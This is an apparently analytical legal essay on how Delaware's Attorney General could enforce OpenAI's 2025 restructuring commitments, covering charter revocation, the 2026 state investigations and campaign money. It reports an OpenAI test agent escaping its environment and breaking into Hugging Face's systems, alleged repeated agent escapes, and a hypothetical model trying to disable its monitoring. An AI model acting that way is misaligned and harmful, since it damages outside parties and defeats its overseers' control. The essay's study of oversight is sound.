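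Public Citizen objected to the deal's basic idea. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject an earlier proposal for a $100 billion stake and argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit business since at least November 2023. On this view, a larger stake would not help, because the charity had already lost control of its assets. But to restore a working charity, a court would have had to replace the board, as in the Hughes case, or separate the nonprofit from the company. Either could have taken years and driven investors away.

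Senator Chris Coons and Governor Matt Meyer of Delaware welcomed the deal. Coons praised it for leaving a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete, and said it strengthened Delaware's position in corporate governance (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Meyer said he was proud that OpenAI would "continue to call Delaware home" (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). His office's release describes the outcome as an agreement by OpenAI "to stay a nonprofit", but only the parent is a nonprofit.

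These statements also show that Delaware had a reason to avoid a long fight with OpenAI, which might have encouraged other companies to leave. No public evidence suggests that this influenced Jennings, but a critic could fairly ask whether a state in that position will bargain as hard as it could.

The defenders' best argument is that, without the review, OpenAI's first proposal could have left the nonprofit with no role in AI safety and the Attorney General with almost no authority over the company's safety decisions. Jennings might have obtained more by holding out, such as an explicit power to halt training or a board with a majority of outsiders. But *Not For Private Gain* concedes that one of its demands, nonprofit control of AGI, would have been hard to combine with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

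## Enforcing OpenAI's commitments: the tools and the 2026 investigation

Jennings had leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed her not to sue. Since the deal closed, the commitments have been only as strong as her means of enforcing them, and those means depend partly on which document each commitment appears in.

### Which commitments are in the certificate

A promise in the PBC's certificate of incorporation binds its directors like any other charter term. OpenAI can change it only by amending the certificate. Other promises exist only in agreements with the two states or in arrangements between the nonprofit and the PBC.

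| Commitment | Where it is written |
| --- | --- |
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | The PBC's certificate |
| The PBC has the nonprofit's mission | The PBC's certificate, which must name a public benefit |
| The nonprofit appoints and removes PBC directors | The PBC's certificate, where Delaware law requires the special voting rights of a class of stock to appear |
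| The Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures | A resolution of the nonprofit's board, a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, and the agreements with the states |
| The committee's chair and a second nonprofit director stay off the PBC's board | The agreements with the states |
| The nonprofit has access to the PBC's research, models and staff | The agreements with the states |
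| OpenAI gives notice of major governance changes | The agreements with the states |
| The PBC follows the principles in the OpenAI Charter | The agreements with the states; the promise to assist a rival project is not in the certificate |

The certificate limits what PBC directors may consider in a safety decision, but the committee's power to overrule them is the weak point because it depends on a resolution and a contract. The nonprofit and the PBC, whose boards largely overlap, could rewrite that contract between themselves, and the agreements with the states are the main obstacle to that.

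The California Department of Justice (2025) made its memorandum with the nonprofit, and the PBC is not a party. If the PBC broke one of the terms, California's claim for breach would therefore be against the nonprofit, which would have to use its control to make the PBC comply.

### What Delaware could do about a broken promise

If the committee ordered OpenAI to hold back a new model and the PBC's executives released it anyway to beat a competitor, that would be one of the clearest possible breaches of the commitments.

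Jennings would probably start with a subpoena. Delaware law lets the Attorney General investigate matters of public peace, safety and justice and subpoena witnesses and evidence, and consumer protection law gives her separate investigative powers. She would have to prove only that her investigation was proper and the material she demanded was relevant, not that OpenAI did anything wrong. OpenAI could ask a court to narrow the demand and could withhold confidential legal advice. Jennings could use a subpoena to find out who ignored the committee's order, but not to take the model off the market.

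She could then ask the Court of Chancery to make OpenAI keep its promise. She would have to show that the Statement of No Objection created an enforceable obligation. California's memorandum is a signed agreement, but the Delaware document is, at least by its title, a statement by the Attorney General with conditions attached. OpenAI could argue that if it fails a condition, she may withdraw the statement but cannot sue for performance. She would answer that OpenAI accepted the conditions and benefited from her decision. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it. She would also need a promise clear enough to enforce. The power to halt a release is clear, but the parties would argue at length over the right to "reasonable" support from the PBC.

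#### A suit over charitable duties

Her most secure legal basis is charity law. Under the *Wier* and *Kirby* decisions, the Attorney General can sue the nonprofit's directors on behalf of its beneficiaries. In the example, she would argue that the directors control the PBC and did nothing while its executives overrode the nonprofit's own committee. She would have to prove disloyalty or bad faith, or that the directors had allowed an obvious threat to the charity's goals. If she won, the court could order the directors to use their control over the PBC. In an extreme case, it could replace them. The judge in the Hughes case similarly concluded that the court would have to appoint trustees.

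Directors can also breach their duties by failing to make a good-faith effort to monitor the central risks of their business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for keeping informed about food safety. An AI developer's models pose an equally central risk. But such claims are hard to prove, because a board with a safety committee that meets and receives reports will usually have met its duty, even if the reports miss the danger.

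OpenAI might reply that Jennings approved the arrangement herself, because under *Kirby* an Attorney General's decision not to challenge a deal is close to ratifying it. That would be a good defense if she complained that the two boards overlap, which she knew in 2025, but it would not excuse what the directors did later.

#### The safety rule in the certificate

The rule that directors may consider only the mission is in the certificate, but it is hard to enforce because it governs their reasons. Someone would have to prove that they weighed revenue when they decided a safety question. Minutes seldom record this, and the directors could argue that the question was about a launch date rather than safety.

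The Attorney General also has no clear right to sue the PBC's directors over this rule, because she is not a stockholder. The nonprofit is a stockholder and could sue them. If its board refused, she could sue the board for neglecting the charity's interests and use the breach of the rule as evidence.

#### Withdrawing the no-objection or seeking revocation

If OpenAI failed to meet the conditions, Jennings could withdraw her Statement of No Objection. This would have little immediate effect, because OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 and the PBC would still exist. To undo the deal, she would have to sue, and a judge would be reluctant to take back shares that Microsoft and other investors have held since then. She would have a much better chance if OpenAI had misled her during the review. Withdrawal alone would mainly make clear that she no longer accepted the deal on the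 beneficiaries' behalf, and it would worry potential investors.

Defying one order probably falls short of the sustained misconduct courts have looked for before revoking a charter, though repeated defiance combined with lies to the states might qualify. The Attorney General would also have to decide which charter to seek to revoke. Revoking the nonprofit's would remove the body that the commitments keep in charge, and revoking the PBC's could give a receiver control of its models. A revocation suit might be more useful for obtaining an interim order, such as a halt to sales of the model until trial, than for revocation itself.

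### The July 2026 incident and Delaware's subpoena

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of the agent only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

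Other incidents came to light afterwards. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about its models' behavior by September 30. On November 2, Baker reported that Delaware had issued an investigative subpoena.

The Hugging Face intrusion does not obviously break any of the eight commitments Delaware announced. OpenAI did not promise that its models would never escape its control. The agent was in an internal test, and the committee's express power to halt applies to releases. To show a breach, Jennings would have to find a failure in the oversight OpenAI had promised her.

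The committee's records would therefore matter more than the technical details of the attack. If they showed that staff had warned the committee in June about weak test environments and that its members had asked no questions, Jennings would have a serious claim that the members had neglected their duties to the charity. If nobody had warned the committee, she would have to ask whether the board had set up any reliable way to receive such warnings. But if the members had heard the warnings, consulted experts and judged the tests safe enough, she would probably lose, even though their judgment turned out to be wrong.

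These questions are central if the subpoena rests on her authority over charities. If it rests on consumer protection law, the investigation would probably focus on what OpenAI told people in Delaware about its safety practices.

### What other states have done

Several states moved before Delaware's subpoena became public, relying on laws that apply to companies wherever they are incorporated.

| State | Action in 2026 | Legal basis | What it can achieve |
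| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa and 14 others | Letter, August 3 | None of its own; the letter refers to consumer protection and privacy laws | Voluntary changes |
| Alabama | Subpoena, announced August 24 | Deceptive trade practices law | Documents and written answers |
| California | Subpoena, around October 1 | The state's investigative powers | Documents and information |
| California | Lawsuit, November 16 | Public nuisance and unfair competition law | Court orders and civil penalties |
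| Delaware | Subpoena, reported November 2 | Possibly charity, corporate or consumer law | Evidence for a later case |

#### The letter and Alabama's subpoena

In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to Altman on the letterhead of the Iowa Department of Justice (2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing. They also asked it to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that this request was narrower than news coverage had suggested. OpenAI could have complied while continuing to train and release models.

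The letter could not compel OpenAI to do anything, though the signatories made clear that they might sue. It asked OpenAI to stop testing, but developers run such tests partly to find out how dangerous a model is, so a long halt could leave OpenAI knowing less about the models it was about to release.

Alabama, one of the 15, then issued a subpoena through its Attorney General's Office. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* contains 16 requests and covers the nonprofit as well as OpenAI's operating companies. Six requests come almost word for word from the August letter, according to The Next Web. One asks OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. These people may be the best witnesses, but some could reasonably fear being named on such a list. The August letter had demanded protection for whistleblowers.

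The Alabama Attorney General's Office wants to establish whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe violated state law. A deceptive trade statute may be hard to apply here, because the agent attacked another company during a private test and no Alabama consumer was buying anything from it. The state would have an easier case if OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards turned out to be false.

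OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report, The Jerusalem Post reported. Delaware could benefit if Alabama shares what it receives with other states, as a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* says it probably will.

#### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, links the investigation to the agreement he had signed a year earlier and its requirement for an internal safety committee.

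Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

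California is asking the court to order an end to the alleged nuisance, issue an injunction and impose civil penalties. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

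The nuisance claim is ambitious because much of the harm California describes, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, has not happened. American courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond traditional uses such as pollution and blocked roads. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. California's courts have been more receptive. In 2017, a state appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made companies pay to remove lead paint hazards from older homes.

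The complaint's title page cites the nuisance statute and the Unfair Competition Law, so Bonta has not based the suit on breach of the 2025 memorandum. This is a little surprising, because he had described the concessions as ensuring that OpenAI would prioritize safety in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

The choice makes tactical sense, though. To prove deception, he can compare OpenAI's public statements with what it did, whereas a claim under the memorandum would require him to establish what the committee's approval right covers and persuade a judge that OpenAI violated it. He could still try to add that claim if the evidence supported it.

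This suit is one of several state actions against OpenAI. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users, Boone reported. In June, 42 attorneys general began a separate investigation, in which New York demanded records on advertising, user data and the treatment of minors, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

### What Delaware's powers add

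A California judge could order OpenAI to test its models more safely. Delaware's Attorney General can ask why the nonprofit's board has not already required this, and she can ask a court to replace directors who failed in their duties. Bonta also has some authority over the nonprofit, but he cannot revoke its charter or the PBC's.

Jennings would not need an injured consumer or a false advertisement to bring a charity case, which could be a considerable advantage if a developer did something dangerous internally. Suppose OpenAI's staff found that a model was trying to disable its monitoring, and the directors let them keep using it for research to avoid delaying a product. No customer would have seen the model or relied on a statement about it, but the directors might still have betrayed the charity's mission.

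The disadvantage of a charity suit is that the judge would mostly examine how the directors reached their decisions, and a careful board can make a terrible mistake without breaching its duties. In a nuisance case, the judge would look mainly at the danger the company created for the public, so a record of careful meetings would be less of a defense.

For the July incident, California's suit is therefore the more direct remedy. Delaware could do more about the weaknesses in the commitments themselves. As a condition of closing her investigation, Jennings might demand that the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC give the committee express authority over training and internal testing. She could also ask for the committee staff and written records that Not For Private Gain has called for. OpenAI could refuse, so her success would depend on how damaging the evidence was and how badly the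 company wanted the investigation to end.

### Whether the committee has used its authority

The Safety and Security Committee is not publicly known to have ordered OpenAI to halt a model since the restructuring. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Reuters described the slowdown as a step taken by the company.

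The committee may have pressed for the slowdown in private. Executives often prefer to reach agreement beforehand with a committee that can stop a release, so a lack of formal orders does not prove that the committee is weak. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee persuaded management, approved management's plan or learned of it afterwards, but Jennings can use her subpoena power to find out.

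She might also look at how information reaches the committee. OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball describes. One had been OpenAI's contact with two groups helping to review the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, which may well be true. But part-time directors rely on employees to bring them bad news, and dismissals like these could make others hesitate to do so. She could reasonably ask whether the committee looked into them.

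### The planned stock listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, Stan reported. In late August, Reuters still described the company as "IPO-bound".

A public listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, which comes from its Class N shares and does not depend on how much of the company it owns. If the PBC sold new shares to the public, the nonprofit's 26% stake would shrink, and any votes that stake carries on matters put to all stockholders would count for less, but the nonprofit could still appoint the board.

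However, the nonprofit would find it harder to use that control. Investors would see the cost of a safety decision in the share price within minutes. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, so if halting a release cut the price by a tenth, the nonprofit would lose about $13 billion on paper. This would worsen the conflict of interest that its warrant already creates.

Over time, investors might also press the nonprofit's board to give up its Class N shares. Jennings could go to court if the board seemed to be selling the nonprofit's control for too little.

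A listing would help outsiders in some ways. OpenAI would have to tell investors about the commitments and the state investigations, and misleading statements would expose it to claims under securities law. As with Anthropic, more stockholders could also afford to sue over the PBC's balancing duty. Some might sue because the company had been too cautious, but the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions would give the directors a strong defense.

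The coalition EyesOnOpenAI wants California to act before any listing. In a release from the Economic Security Project, the coalition asks Bonta to assess whether the nonprofit's governance provides independent oversight and protects against conflicts of interest. Teri Olle, who directs the project's California branch, argues that he should revisit the 2025 agreement and that the unresolved questions are a potential liability for OpenAI's investors.

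The share sale doesn't need either Attorney General's approval, but both would have more leverage before it than after. OpenAI would have to disclose a lawsuit over the nonprofit's control, or the withdrawal of Delaware's Statement of No Objection, as a serious risk, and either could delay the offering. Once the public owned shares, an order that disrupted the PBC would also hurt shareholders who had no part in the breach, and a judge would have to consider their losses before granting it.

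## Why revocation is seldom sought

An Attorney General may decide not to seek revocation even with strong evidence that a company misused its powers. Revocation hurts people who did nothing wrong, and the law lets her choose other cases or other remedies. She also has to win elections, and her state gets part of its revenue from incorporation fees. Some of these considerations would do more than others to deter a case against an AI developer.

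### Harm to bystanders

Prosecutors and judges have been wary of destroying large firms since the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, although Andersen was a partnership and no court revoked a charter. The firm had about 85,000 employees in March 2002, when federal prosecutors indicted it for obstructing an investigation of its client Enron. Clients left within weeks, and the firm stopped auditing public companies after its conviction in June. Most of the people who lost their jobs had done no work for Enron. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

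New York has since tried twice to end well-known organizations, and judges refused both times.

In August 2020 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group chartered there as a nonprofit in 1871. She accused its leaders of spending its money on private flights, holidays and favors for friends. In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the claims for dissolution but let the rest proceed. He accepted that the complaint described serious greed and self-dealing, but he found that the victims were the association and its members, and he did not see the kind of public harm that would justify a "corporate death penalty". James had not alleged that the NRA existed mainly to commit such wrongs or that it could no longer do legitimate work. Cohen was also concerned about the members' rights of speech and assembly. On the narrower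 claims, a jury in 2024 ordered the NRA's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, to repay more than $4 million, and Cohen barred him from paid work there for ten years.

The other case concerned Donald Trump's companies, which had given lenders and insurers inflated values for their properties. In September 2023 Justice Arthur Engoron ordered the cancellation of the companies' business certificates, a step toward dissolving them. He withdrew that order in February 2024. He thought the defendants likely to continue the fraud unless a court restrained them, but he considered cancellation unnecessary because he had kept an independent monitor in place and ordered the companies to accept an outside director of compliance. According to H2O, he thought dissolution inappropriate because there was little risk of future fraud, but that account omits the role of this oversight. An appeals court threw out the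 financial penalty in August 2025 and left the oversight in place.

Neither ruling binds Delaware's courts, but a developer's lawyers would cite them. Cohen's reasoning would help the developer less than it helped the NRA. If a company trains a model that its own charter forbids, the company benefits while outsiders bear the risk, which is close to the public harm that Cohen found missing in the NRA's case.

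Engoron's reasoning is a bigger obstacle. A judge could appoint an expert to monitor the developer from inside, with access to its evaluations and a duty to report to the court, and would almost certainly try this before revoking the charter. The Attorney General would have to show that a monitor had failed or was bound to fail, for example because the staff had hidden test results or because the harm could occur between two reports.

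The harm to bystanders would also be distributed differently than it was at Andersen. AI researchers are in demand and would find work quickly. Many customers could switch to another developer's model, with some cost and delay, unlike the customers of a local power company. Investors would probably lose the most, because model weights lose value quickly in a slow sale. Pension funds hold shares in listed companies the size of Anthropic, so the loss would reach people with no say in the company's safety decisions.

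### Petitions to Delaware

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, a Delaware corporation with a long record of safety and environmental violations. The deaths and this record made Massey a promising target for revocation, if the Attorney General were ever going to seek it against a large company.

In 2011, three campaign groups sought the revocation of Massey Energy's charter. Free Speech For People's *Delaware Attorney General Asked to Revoke Massey Energy’s Corporate Charter* (2011) announced a September 16 meeting with Attorney General Beau Biden's office and a petition with 35,000 names. The groups' letter, *Request to Investigate Revocation of Massey Energy Company Corporate Charters*, asked Biden to investigate Massey and its Delaware subsidiaries for repeated and sustained violations of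 law.

They had some support from the courts. In May 2011, Vice Chancellor Strine of the Delaware Court of Chancery had written in a stockholder case, *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, that Delaware law does not "charter law breakers". But he refused to stop the sale of Massey to another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources.

The petition seems to have led to no action. A spokesman for the Delaware Department of Justice said it was "under review", according to Common Dreams (2011). *Massey 'Death Penalty' Push Faces Long Odds* (Weinberger, 2011) had already reported that lawyers thought the campaign faced steep challenges. There is no public record of a revocation suit, even though Section 284 still gave relators a role at the time. There is also no public record of Biden's reasons for not bringing one.

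Biden's inaction can be defended. Alpha had completed its purchase by the time the groups met his office, so revocation would have penalized a new owner. Federal prosecutors were also pursuing the matter. Alpha agreed in December 2011 to pay $209 million over the disaster, and Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, later spent a year in prison for conspiring to violate mine safety standards. An Attorney General with a small staff could reasonably leave the case to federal prosecutors.

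A similar petition against Chevron is sometimes mentioned alongside Massey's, but evidence that anyone filed one in Delaware is hard to find. The State Impact Center's *Delaware AG Filed Lawsuit Against Fossil Fuel Companies Over Climate Deception* (2020) describes a different case, in which Jennings sued Chevron, BP, ExxonMobil, Shell and others for allegedly misleading the public about climate change. She asked for money and did not seek to revoke the companies' charters. The companies tried to move the case to federal court, and the federal appeals court unanimously ruled against them. Although Jennings had chosen a much milder remedy than revocation, years passed before a judge could consider the merits.

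This record suggests that a petition to revoke an AI developer's charter will probably fail, even after deaths. A petition for a smaller remedy has better prospects. Public Citizen and others asked the Attorneys General to protect OpenAI's charitable assets and got a review and a set of commitments. Jennings's subpoena to OpenAI shows that she is willing to investigate an AI company over an incident in which nobody died. Biden is not known to have done as much about Massey.

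### What incorporations are worth to Delaware

Delaware collects roughly $2 billion a year from franchise taxes and related company fees, according to 2025 estimates. This is between a quarter and a third of the state's general revenue, or nearly $2,000 per resident, and it helps the state do without a sales tax. Many Wilmington lawyers also earn their living from corporate cases.

Some large companies have moved their incorporation out of Delaware. Tesla went to Texas in June 2024, after the Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's pay package, and Dropbox went to Nevada in 2025. The legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which made it harder for stockholders to sue over deals with a controlling owner. Coinbase announced a move to Texas later that year. The register has not shrunk noticeably, and Delaware still had more than two million entities in 2025.

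The people who profit from this business defend it. During the 2026 legislative elections, law firms paid for advertisements against two progressive challengers in the Wilmington area, News From The States reported. One challenger, Rob Bahnsen, was running for the seat held by a sponsor of Senate Bill 21. "Nobody gives away a million dollars for free," Bahnsen said of the firms' donation to one advocacy group. A lawyer associated with one of the groups said the group wanted a "healthy business climate".

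Losing one AI developer would hardly affect Delaware's budget, since even the top franchise tax of $250,000 a year is only about one eight-thousandth of what the state collects. The risk is that other companies would see the case and leave too. How many would leave depends on the grounds for the suit. A bank or a drug company would have little reason to worry if the Attorney General sued because a developer had repeatedly broken a clause in its own charter and lied about it. But if she argued that building powerful AI is in itself a misuse of corporate powers, companies with controversial products would consider reincorporating elsewhere, such as in Texas.

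The state's interest therefore weighs heavily against a broad theory and much less against a narrow one. Delaware also attracts companies with predictable law, and they may value a state that punishes obvious abuse. Still, the governor and legislature, who changed the law to keep companies and who decide the budget of the Attorney General's department, would probably not welcome the first contested revocation of a major company's charter.

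### Whether a company could leave first

Section 266 of the corporation law lets a Delaware corporation convert to a corporation of another state. The procedure is short:

1. The board adopts a resolution approving the conversion.
2. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. Until August 2022, the section required the consent of every stockholder.
3. The company pays what it owes and files a certificate of conversion with the Delaware Secretary of State, along with the papers that the new state requires.

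A company that moves out of Delaware stays the same legal person, with the same staff, contracts and debts. Section 266 preserves its earlier obligations and keeps Delaware law in force for matters that arose before the move, so a suit for damages could continue. A revocation suit would serve little purpose, because the company would no longer have a Delaware charter to revoke.

Section 266 does not stop a company from converting while such a suit is pending, and the Secretary of State does not check for lawsuits before accepting a certificate. To keep the company in Delaware until judgment, the Attorney General would have to ask the Court of Chancery for an order under section 283. She would have a good chance of getting one if the underlying case was sound. The order would let the company train, sell and hire as before, so the objection that defeated the request to shut down the association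 in *Young* would not apply. A judge would also dislike a defendant leaving mid-case.

The timing of a move also matters in stockholder suits. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court gave TripAdvisor's directors wide discretion to move the company to Nevada. It stressed that they had acted on a "clear day", when the move would not help them avoid any pending or threatened lawsuit. Directors who moved their company after receiving a subpoena could not count on the same treatment.

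An organization threatened with dissolution may try to move to another state. In January 2021, five months after New York Attorney General Letitia James sued to dissolve the NRA, it filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would reincorporate there. A federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy in May, finding that the NRA had filed it to gain an unfair advantage over James and escape her oversight. The NRA remained a New York corporation, but the dispute took up months.

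OpenAI's promise of advance notice gives Delaware protection it would otherwise lack. OpenAI is still a private company with a few large stockholders, who could sign a written consent and file the certificate on the same day. California's terms require at least 21 days' notice. If Delaware's period is similar, Jennings would have time to seek an injunction before the move took effect, though she would still have to give the court a reason to stop it.

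Anthropic is not publicly known to have made such a promise to Delaware. But as a listed company, it must tell its stockholders about a planned conversion. Even if the founders approved the conversion in writing with their voting majority, federal securities rules would generally require the company to inform the other stockholders at least 20 days before it took effect. Delaware would therefore get about as much warning from Anthropic as from OpenAI, provided the Attorney General's office read the filings.

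A company that reincorporates in another state also comes under that state's attorney general. The Texas attorney general can seek forfeiture of a charter, and Ken Paxton used that power in 2024 against Annunciation House, a Catholic charity in El Paso that shelters migrants. He accused it of harboring people who were in the country illegally. The Texas Supreme Court let him proceed in May 2025, without deciding whether the accusation was true. An AI developer that moved to Texas to avoid an ambitious attorney general in Delaware could therefore face the same risk there.

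### Money and the 2026 election

Jennings ran for a third term in 2026, and AI money played an unusually large part in the race. It supported her.

Baker (2026) traced the largest sum in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*. Anthropic reported giving $40 million since February to Public First Action, a national group that favors regulating AI. Public First Action gave $525,000 to the Statehouse Fund, which began a $500,000 campaign for Jennings in August. The campaign's advertisements praised her lawsuits against the Trump administration and do not appear to have mentioned AI.

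| Source of money in the Democratic primary | Amount | Beneficiary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statehouse Fund | $500,000 | Jennings |
| Jennings's own campaign | About $475,000, spent or in the bank | Jennings |
| Justice For All PAC | About $150,000 | Jennings |
| Dwayne Bensing's campaign | About $125,000, spent or in the bank | Bensing |
| Patty Rickman's campaign | About $10,600, spent or in the bank | Rickman |

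Bensing, a civil rights lawyer, thought the office had been too lenient with corporations and accused Jennings of "cozying up" to companies she should be regulating. He also argued that OpenAI's restructuring had made the company less safe. Jennings's campaign manager called the Statehouse Fund "a pro-regulation group" and credited her with keeping OpenAI under a nonprofit. Anthropic said its donations paid for education and policy advocacy and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. Bensing asked why, in that case, Anthropic had not given to a charity that stays out of politics.

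The Justice For All PAC has a thin connection to OpenAI. Michael Houghton, the Wilmington lawyer who provided most of the PAC's money, once did limited legal work for the company. He told Baker that he took no part in the restructuring talks and that OpenAI had given the PAC nothing.

Jennings won the September primary easily (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*). Her Republican opponent, the Army veteran Dave Graham, had entered the race only in late August. On November 3, Democrats won every statewide office, as they have in each election since 2016 (Baker, 2026, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*; Byrne, 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*). As an incumbent with the governor's support in a strongly Democratic state, Jennings might well have won without the Statehouse Fund.

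The donations create a conflict of interest. If Jennings acts against OpenAI, its lawyers can point out that a competitor's money helped re-elect her, and critics can make the same point if she leaves Anthropic alone. No public evidence suggests that the money has influenced her, and her office's subpoena to OpenAI became public the day before the general election. Still, a defendant in a revocation suit would have good reason to raise the donations, and the public might take the accusation seriously.

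An AI developer facing revocation could easily afford to outspend everyone else in the next race for Attorney General. AI-focused political groups had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*). In Delaware, outside groups spent a little over $3 million on all down-ballot races combined, three times as much as in the previous midterm elections (Carlin, 2026, *Delaware faces a future of outsized campaign spending*). The next Attorney General race is not due until 2030, so Jennings now has about as much political freedom as an elected official ever gets.

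### The case for reviving revocation

A few legal scholars think states should use the power more. They argue that a large company can treat fines as a cost of doing business but cannot budget for the loss of its charter. They also argue that because the state granted the charter for the public's benefit, it should be willing to take it back from a company that keeps breaking the law.

The proposals differ mainly in who should decide. Thomas Linzey, writing in the Pace Environmental Law Review in the 1990s, wanted citizens to be able to start revocation cases over environmental violations when the attorney general would not. Delaware has since done the opposite by deleting the reference to relators from section 284. Kyle Noonan argued in the George Washington Law Review in 2012 for a federal revocation penalty. A federal penalty would address Delaware's conflict of interest, because the federal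 government does not depend on incorporation fees and a company could not escape the penalty by moving to Nevada.

Gabriel Markoff questioned the fear of collateral damage in his 2013 study *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Among listed companies convicted in federal court between 2001 and 2010, he found none that had gone out of business because of the conviction. If he is right, officials have drawn too strong a lesson from the collapse of one accounting firm, Arthur Andersen. But the finding supports tougher prosecution more than revocation, because a company can continue operating after a conviction but not after losing its charter.

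The best argument against reviving charter revocation is that officials would use it against their political enemies. Alabama kept the NAACP out of the state for eight years, and Paxton tried to close a migrant shelter. James had called the NRA a "terrorist organization" before she took office, so the NRA could portray her suit as revenge. An Attorney General who got used to revoking charters could threaten an AI developer because its model gave answers she disliked. Requiring proof of sustained and serious misconduct reduces that danger, but it leaves most broken safety promises outside section 284.

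### When the threat is credible

Revocation might be useful even if nobody ever carries it out. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators do best when they can start with persuasion, then escalate through warnings and fines to a devastating penalty, such as the loss of a license. Companies cooperate with the milder measures because they know harsher ones can follow. The harshest penalty does little by itself, since a company will not believe that an official would destroy it over a minor breach.

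Delaware's Attorney General can take more of these steps against OpenAI than against Anthropic, because she can also act through OpenAI's charity. Against Anthropic, she would have little besides consumer law before resorting to section 284. A threat to revoke Anthropic's charter would therefore be less credible, even if the misconduct were the same.

Suppose the developer with the pause clause has trained Model X past risk level R for the first time, and the Attorney General threatens to revoke its charter. The developer's lawyers would tell the board that no Delaware court has revoked the charter of a large working company on such grounds, and that a judge would appoint a monitor first. The board would probably promise to do better, then carry on. The Attorney General would also have reason not to sue, because losing a weak case in the Delaware Supreme Court could undermine every later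 threat.

Suppose the court has ordered the developer to hold back Model X, and the developer has secretly given copies to a business partner. The milder remedy has failed. The misconduct is repeated and includes defiance of a court, which was enough for the Court of Chancery to dissolve DNARx. If the Attorney General also has an order keeping the company in Delaware, and a plan for moving its customers to other services and keeping the model's weights under control, the board would have to take her seriously.

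OpenAI's board may fear a lawsuit more than the judgment, because Attorney General Jennings could demand documents and question executives under oath. Even a case OpenAI expected to win could be expensive before its planned stock listing. This gives Jennings bargaining power, provided she has strong enough evidence to sue in good faith.

The Attorney General must also be careful about what she demands in return. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use the threat of enforcement to punish or suppress speech. If she threatened a developer's charter soon after it had lobbied against an AI bill, the developer could accuse her of retaliation. A demand for outside testing of Model X before release would be much safer, because it concerns the conduct at issue and leaves the company free to say what it likes.
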